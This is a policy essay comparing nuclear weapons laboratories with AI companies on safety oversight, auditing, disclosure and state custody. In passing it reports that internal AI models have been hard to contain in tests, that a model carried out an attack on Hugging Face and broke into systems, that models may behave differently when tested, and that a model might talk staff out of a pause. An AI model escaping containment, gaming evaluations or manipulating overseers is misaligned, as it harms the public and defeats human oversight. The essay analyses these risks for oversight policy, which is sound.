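Anthropic made its most important policy change in February 2026. Since 2023 it had promised to pause training or release if its safeguards did not match the dangers of its models, but it dropped the commitment to do so even if its competitors did not. In November the Center for AI Safety cited that decision in a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). More than 1,000 people signed the statement.

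A company can argue that pausing alone would hand the lead to less careful rivals. Anthropic says it wants the whole industry to adopt a pace that outsiders can verify. It also paused some of its work in July and August without having promised to. But a company can also decide against a voluntary pause, and it will feel the most pressure to keep going when it is close to losing its lead.

On November 24, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many staff at both companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and these internal models have been hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its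 releases. Anthropic said that it may slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

These fears are hard to weigh from outside, but it is a good sign that staff talk about them. At Los Alamos before 2013, the worried criticality engineers mostly left. It is more troubling that staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The July attack came from a model that OpenAI never intended to release. Rules that apply when a company releases a model, including the early access in Executive Order 14409, would do little about one it keeps for internal use.

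### Outside checks on the companies

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which SpaceX owns, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29 (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), *AISN #83*). "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. The Accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met officials from the president's AI task force.

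Each company has agreed to form a team that monitors model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls, all by December 31. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

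The companies will hire the auditors themselves, which gives an auditor a reason to keep the client happy. Financial auditors have the same conflict, but the law regulates them and investors can sue them. The AI companies' auditors will also be less independent than the Safety Board. Congress set up the Board, so a contractor cannot replace an inspector who asks awkward questions. But an auditor whose contract allows it might see the drafts and meetings that DOE now keeps from the Board.

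Courts could be a stronger check. On November 16 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). OpenAI has admitted that it missed early warnings, which may help the state. Alabama's attorney general had already subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and other states had asked it to preserve documents. New Mexico has had to fight DOE through permits and settlements for decades, and federal immunity, which a private company doesn't have, has protected DOE from some penalties.

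A lawsuit comes after the harm, though, and this one could discourage the next company from publishing a candid report. US law deals with this problem in aviation by keeping accident investigation separate from liability. Courts may not use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions as evidence in a damages suit, but AI has no equivalent rule.

Government testing before release has so far depended on the companies' cooperation. On May 5 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced voluntary agreements with several leading developers for early access to their models, according to a summary by the accounting firm EY. Fortune (2026) reported that the announcement later disappeared from the department's website. The June executive order made early access official policy but kept it voluntary.

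Even mandatory testing before release would not have prevented the 2026 incidents, because they happened during such tests. A regulator would also need authority over how companies test. An August letter to Meta from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and a duty to disclose incidents. It described misconfigurations with outside partners as "unacceptable when the stakes are this high".

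### The two records side by side

The companies have been quicker than the laboratories to stop work and, for the most part, to tell the public. Anthropic halted its hacking tests within a day, whereas NNSA took eight years to stop work at PF-4 after first finding its criticality program deficient. Stopping disrupted the companies less, because a company can run the same test again next month, while the government had no other place to make pits. Competition may also have helped, because each disclosure put pressure on the next company.

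The laboratories are subject to stronger outside inspection than the companies, even though that inspection has weakened. Most of the evidence against the laboratories exists because somebody had a legal right to inspect them, while the companies' record depends much more on what they chose to investigate and publish. The companies' failures resemble the laboratories'. Staff got used to warnings, nobody had settled a contractor's duties, and safeguards did not cover the riskiest work. Neither private nor state ownership prevented such failures.

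In the table, "evidence missing" marks a point on which the public record is too thin for a comparison.

| | Weapons laboratories | AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | NNSA field offices at each laboratory and Safety Board inspectors, who now have less access | By invitation, with terms the company negotiates. External auditors due by December 31, 2026 |
| Disclosure | Formal incident reports and, until the Board paused them, published weekly inspection reports. Some early releases stayed secret for years | Mostly voluntary. One day after OpenAI made the connection, about seven weeks after Google's contractor says it told developers |
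| Penalties | Fee cuts, up to 90 percent of the at-risk fee in one year, and fines that DOE often reduces | Lost time and delayed products. Evidence missing on legal penalties: California's suit is undecided |
| Vetting | Federal background checks for access to secrets. They did not catch Hall, and the Manhattan Project relied on a British assurance about Fuchs | Evidence missing: outsiders cannot tell how thoroughly companies check staff with access to weights |
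| Power to stop work | Contractor or NNSA. Used at PF-4 in 2013, when most of the criticality staff had left | The company, which has used it quickly. The government also forced a halt to Fable 5 through export controls |
| Theft of the most valuable secrets | Proven, by at least three wartime spies | Evidence missing: no publicly confirmed theft of frontier weights, and no outside measure of security levels |

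## How far the laboratories' record carries over to AI

The weapons laboratories have a longer list of known lapses than the AI companies, but this may partly reflect better inspection. Resident federal inspectors have reported on Los Alamos every week, congressional auditors and DOE's inspector general have examined the weapons complex for decades, and contractors have to report their own incidents. No AI company has had inspectors of this kind.

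### Lapses that somebody found

The number of lapses the public hears about depends on both how many happened and what share somebody found and published. If a laboratory had 100 lapses in a year and inspectors published 60 of them, while a company had 200 and published 10, the laboratory would appear to have six times as many lapses as the company but would really have half as many.

The number of lapses on record depends partly on who is looking for them. Federal overseers or the Safety Board's staff found six of the 15 criticality violations at PF-4 in early 2013. Without them, the count would have been nine. Anthropic looked for break-ins by its own models only after OpenAI had disclosed one. According to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), xAI put Grok 4 on sale in 2025 and published no safety assessment until a month later. A laboratory, by contrast, normally cannot start work in a nuclear building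 until DOE has approved its safety analysis.

When two people search independently, statisticians can estimate how many cases both missed. Suppose one finds 20 lapses, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second searcher caught half of what the first found, so probably caught about half of all the lapses, which puts the total near 30. The two lists together contain 25, so about five remain unknown. Someone could try this at PF-4, where the contractor's staff and the federal inspectors both look for violations. It would be much harder at an AI company, where outside investigators have mostly worked from records the company provided.

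Secrecy has also hidden lapses in the weapons complex, especially in its early decades. People living near Rocky Flats did not learn of the 1957 plutonium release until more than twelve years later. The excellent record of the nuclear propulsion program that DOE and the Navy share needs the same caution, because Congress excluded the program from the Safety Board's oversight and fewer outsiders have searched it for faults. The record probably is good, though, because a reactor accident on a ship that visits foreign ports would be hard to hide.

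The laboratories' record may soon look better because fewer lapses are reported. The Safety Board has paused publication of its weekly reports, and two senior Democrats in Congress say DOE has removed the standard system for reporting incidents. A shorter list of lapses in 2027 would therefore not be evidence that PF-4 had become safer.

The causes of the laboratories' lapses are better evidence about AI than the number of lapses, because detection bias distorts counts much more than explanations. The investigation of the 2011 photograph established how one person who had not read a sign defeated three controls, and that finding holds regardless of how many similar cases went unnoticed elsewhere.

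### How much each fact should change a belief

A short calculation can show how far a fact should move someone. It concerns the claim that state custody would give frontier AI a stronger safety culture than private companies do. The probabilities below are illustrative guesses, since nobody has measured them. Take someone who starts at 50 percent, with no view either way. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false:

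new belief = (old belief × probability if true) ÷ (old belief × probability if true + (1 − old belief) × probability if false)

The weapons complex has had many lapses in eighty years, but so would almost any organization that handled plutonium for so long. The probability of such a record is therefore high either way, say 0.90 if the claim is true and 0.98 if it is false. Someone who gave the claim a 50 percent chance before considering the accidents, fires and lost disks would now give it 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.49), or 48 percent, a drop of two points.

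The government also cut back oversight that it had set up after earlier lapses. An owner with a strong safety culture might sometimes do this, for example when a new administration wanted faster work, so say the probability is 0.3. An owner with a weak safety culture would do it more often, say with probability 0.6. The probability that the government has a strong safety culture then falls from 50 percent to 0.15 ÷ (0.15 + 0.30), or 33 percent.

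| Evidence | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Ratio | Belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many lapses in eighty years | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 48% |
| Government cut back oversight after reform | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 33% |
| Leading AI company dropped a safety promise | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.50 | 60% |

How much an event should change our belief that an organization is careless depends on how much more likely the event is in a careless organization than in a careful one. Both kinds have fires, so a fire is weak evidence of carelessness. They differ more in how they treat the people who check for fires when checking slows production. Cutbacks in oversight are also less open to detection bias, because empty Board seats and rewritten directives are public whether or not an inspector is in the building.

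A long list of lapses is even weaker evidence if a strong safety culture makes people report more. If the extra reporting raised the probability in the first row from 0.90 to 0.98, the list would not change the belief.

The third row covers the companies because the claim compares two kinds of owner. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if its competitors did not, which is somewhat more likely if companies have the weaker safety culture. Multiplying the three ratios gives odds of about 0.69 to 1, or a probability of 41 percent. This treats the three facts as independent, but they are not fully independent, because lapses prompt reforms and weak oversight allows lapses.

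The guess that matters most is 0.3. A defender of DOE could say that most of the recent cuts came from one administration and reveal little about state ownership in general. Someone who accepted this might raise the probability to 0.5, and the cutbacks alone would then lower the belief only to 45 percent. A critic would answer that, according to the Board's former chairman Bruce Hamilton, pressure to limit the Board goes back more than a decade, under three presidents.

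The starting point also matters. A person who begins at 80 percent and accepts the original figures for the cutbacks ends at 67 percent. Supporters can therefore take the record seriously and still favor state custody, particularly if their main concern is theft or the concentration of power in private hands.

### Plutonium and AI models

All this assumes that plutonium work is a fair guide to AI work. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She writes that AI does its harm after release, when people use models for malicious ends, and cites two experts who find nothing in the nuclear world comparable to releasing a powerful model to the public. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) makes a related objection, that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy,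 while nuclear weapons have one use.

Others think the comparison is still useful. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear past and found that many of those lessons do not depend on the two technologies being alike, since learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful in itself. The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025) went further. It described the two challenges as similar and called for clear federal rules.

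Gibbons's objection applies most strongly to copying nuclear treaties or launch procedures. It applies less to using the laboratories' record, much of which concerns how people behave when the same department sets the deadlines and judges whether the work is safe. People working on AI could behave the same way. But four differences between nuclear and AI hazards affect how far the record applies to AI.

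Plutonium is scarce and hard to make, and stealing it leaves the owner with less, whereas copying model weights leaves the original in place and, as Hastings-Woodhouse notes, cannot be undone. Weights are therefore more like the bomb designs the laboratories lost than the plutonium in their vaults. This makes the laboratories' espionage record more relevant to AI, and that record is evidence against a state project being able to keep a long lead. According to Hatz, the philosopher Toby Ord argued from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that even with security like that of wartime Los Alamos, key ideas would leak at a similar rate and rivals would stay close behind. A project that had put off its safety research until the last stage would then have hardly any time for it.

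The difference also makes AI harder to inspect. An inspector at a uranium plant can measure how enriched the uranium is, but Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a computation leaves no physical trace showing whether it was allowed. A Safety Board inspector can see a container in the wrong glovebox, while an AI inspector would have to read logs, test results and plans, which an owner can withhold much more easily than access to a building. If the owner denied the inspector documents and meetings, as DOE has done to the Board's staff, the inspector would have almost nothing to examine.

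Physicists also understand plutonium well enough to calculate how close a given arrangement of it is to a self-sustaining chain reaction, set a mass limit, and design procedures so that an accident would take two independent failures. Nobody can set a comparable limit for an AI model, because developers cannot reliably predict what a larger model will be able to do, and a model may behave differently when it can detect that it is being tested. Hastings-Woodhouse contrasts this with power reactors, whose designers must show that a large core meltdown is expected less than once in 10,000 years. Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe differ so widely that no similar figure would be convincing.

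The steep fall in criticality accidents after the 1960s is the best evidence for state custody, but it came largely from standards and equipment based on well-understood physics. A government that took over AI tomorrow would have no equivalent, which weakens that evidence. The closest match in the laboratories' history is the period from 1945 to the early 1960s, when experimenters were still learning and all three criticality deaths at Los Alamos occurred. But private developers have no equivalent either, so this difference is weak evidence about which owner would do better.

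The laboratories have also never had customers, so their record is not evidence of whether a government would release AI models more carefully than a company does. This difference may favor state custody, because an owner that does not need the revenue can more easily hold a model back. In *Against historic normalization*, the historian Tooze passes on a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a massive stock market crash, as stopping the AI boom might. Public ownership would not remove that danger, because a government answers to voters with savings in the stock market. A government can also hold back a model without owning any part of its developer, as the US government did with Anthropic's Fable 5 for more than two weeks in June. A secret project would also lose one safety benefit of release, which is that outsiders find faults, as Amazon's researchers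 did with Fable 5.

Finally, AI changes much faster than weapons work. Hastings-Woodhouse reported in 2025 that OpenAI's safety framework required new tests whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) doubled, Anthropic's whenever it grew fourfold and Google DeepMind's whenever it grew sixfold. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, tests would be due about every four, seven and nine months, respectively. Five years after the Safety Board asked for clearer rules on safety analyses, DOE still had no date for them. A state AI project that wrote rules at that pace would replace its models before the rules for them were finished.

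Gibbons finds the nuclear analogy helpful on one point, the danger of giving enormous responsibility to a single person. The heads of AI companies decide alone whether to release models that could eventually harm millions of people, and an American president can order a nuclear launch alone. Members of Congress have proposed limiting the president's power, polls find most Americans uncomfortable with it, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree to a launch. This complicates Aschenbrenner's argument that no CEO should command superintelligence, because one person would still command it if the government treated AI as it treats nuclear weapons.

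### Safeguards and the failures they would have to prevent

A government could give an AI project better protections than the laboratories had. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven, and the table compares each with the laboratories' history.

| Safeguard | What happened in the weapons program | Would it have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Staff report at fixed intervals and whenever a listed danger sign appears | At Y-12 in 1958 a supervisor noticed a leak and did not log it | Yes, if leaks were on the list |
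| Any technical employee can stop work | At PF-4 in 2011 the first person to see the danger suggested moving the plutonium back | Not by itself, since stopping was already the rule |
| A board of experts must approve each major step | In 2019 DOE refused the Safety Board's advice on the Savannah River tritium plants | Yes, while the board had members |
| Auditors, and a separate team to estimate risk | After the Board complained in 2006, Los Alamos replied that it did not consider an accidental chain reaction credible | Probably, if the team had its own experts |
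| A body that tracks rivals, separate from the builders | Some Manhattan Project scientists later blamed wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress for a lack of caution | Perhaps |
| A project to develop ways of verifying treaties | No matching failure | Unclear |
| A limit on how far AI may speed up research | NNSA pushed for faster pit production while its federal staff shrank | Yes, if the limit depended on the number of reviewers |

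The laboratories' history is most discouraging about the power to stop work, but Hastings-Woodhouse adds two details that might make a difference. One senior person, chosen by rotation, would have to carry out any pause a technical employee requested, so the employee would not first have to persuade a supervisor. The senior person would have no contact with the model, in case it had become persuasive enough to talk them out of the pause. The employee would then have to justify the pause to the audit and risk teams, perhaps within an hour. Because she accepts that someone could abuse this power to sabotage the project, a pause would lapse without approval from higher up.

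The technical staff would present the board with a safety case, which is their argument for continuing. The board would vote before training began, before its later stages, before staff used the model internally, and each time the model got access to new systems or data. Approval would take more than a simple majority. DOE already requires something similar when a contractor changes its work in a nuclear building, but the requirement did not prevent three of the glovebox fires at PF-4. An AI project has an advantage here because its computers can block the model's new access until someone records the board's approval, while a glovebox furnace will heat whatever a worker puts in it.

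But Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet write a convincing safety case for models much more capable than today's. A project that followed her rules would probably have to pause, perhaps for a long time, and she thinks it should accept that. A state AI project might instead exempt itself from such rules, as NNSA did when it exempted its underground laboratory in Nevada from fire rules against its own experts' advice.

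She also wants safety disputes to go to a panel outside the objector's chain of command, as they can at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. DOE has a process for technical disagreements too. The workers who packed the WIPP drums needed a simpler process, because they had seen foam and smoke but had no technical theory to defend. A channel for AI staff should therefore accept a report that something looks wrong without requiring an explanation.

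Hastings-Woodhouse's seven safeguards include no minimum number of safety staff, which may be the largest gap. In 2013 the shortage of criticality analysts did more to stop work at PF-4 than any missing rule. AI has even fewer safety specialists to draw on. She cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk, and she expects the project to hire many of the people who know the subject. The government could halt new training whenever the number of qualified reviewers fell below a set level.

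### When the owner controls the inspectors

Almost all of these protections depend on people the president appoints or can dismiss. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general for the project. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general at once, including those at the Departments of Defense and Energy, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. Hastings-Woodhouse also considers the Nuclear Regulatory Commission the closest model for a board with binding power. That June the president dismissed one of the commission's members, Christopher Hanson, who said he was fired without cause.

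AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) reports that AI companies hope to get between five and fifty gigawatts of extra electricity from nuclear power by 2028, and argues that the push to supply them is undermining nuclear regulation. A government with its own AI project would want the electricity for itself, which would give it one more reason to loosen the rules.

The government can lower the standard as well as replace the inspector. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) warns of a race to the bottom in how officials assess AI models for military and intelligence use. It argues that the models should have to meet the established risk thresholds that apply to other safety-critical defense systems. Officials can weaken such thresholds without owning an AI company, but a private developer can object. Anthropic took its dispute with the Pentagon to court and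 won one of its two cases. An operating contractor that depended on the government for all its income would be much less likely to sue. The government could also classify the evidence, which a company cannot do.

Private ownership does not guarantee independent inspectors either. Elon Musk ran xAI while leading a federal office with authority over procurement, staffing at regulatory agencies and government technology, which *Pathways to AGI* calls an extreme conflict of interest. State ownership would make such a conflict permanent, because every administration would both develop AI and inspect it.

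The companies could also inspect each other. Bhardwaj's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* argues that one AI company's accident would damage them all, and that the nuclear industry offers a model for self-regulation. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff from some plants to inspect others. The institute oversees commercial reactors, not the laboratories, and it had two advantages that AI companies lack. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could shut down a plant that ignored its peers, and most utilities in 1979 had their own territories, so they had little reason to hide their methods from each other.

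Another answer is to share ownership among several countries, so that no single government could dismiss the inspectors. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* favors an international project with a monopoly on developing AGI. Besides the monopoly, the project's main aim would be to make it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. Such a project would have to trust other governments' vetting, as General Groves trusted Britain's vetting of Klaus Fuchs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* concedes that a project shared among allies would be less secure than a national one, though more secure than a company's.

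Rivals may also see an international project as a disguise for American control. Hatz cites a study that concluded this was why the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. LaRoche and Panda argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026) that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than designing international frameworks.

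Among the laboratories' domestic overseers, those outside the executive branch have best kept their independence. GAO answers to Congress and was still publishing critical reports about NNSA in 2026. But the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws, so GAO could report on a training run but not stop one. A state can stop federal work where Congress has allowed it to, as New Mexico can at WIPP through its waste permit. No state has a similar permit for a data center's training runs, and Congress would have to pass a law before such a permit could bind a federal project.
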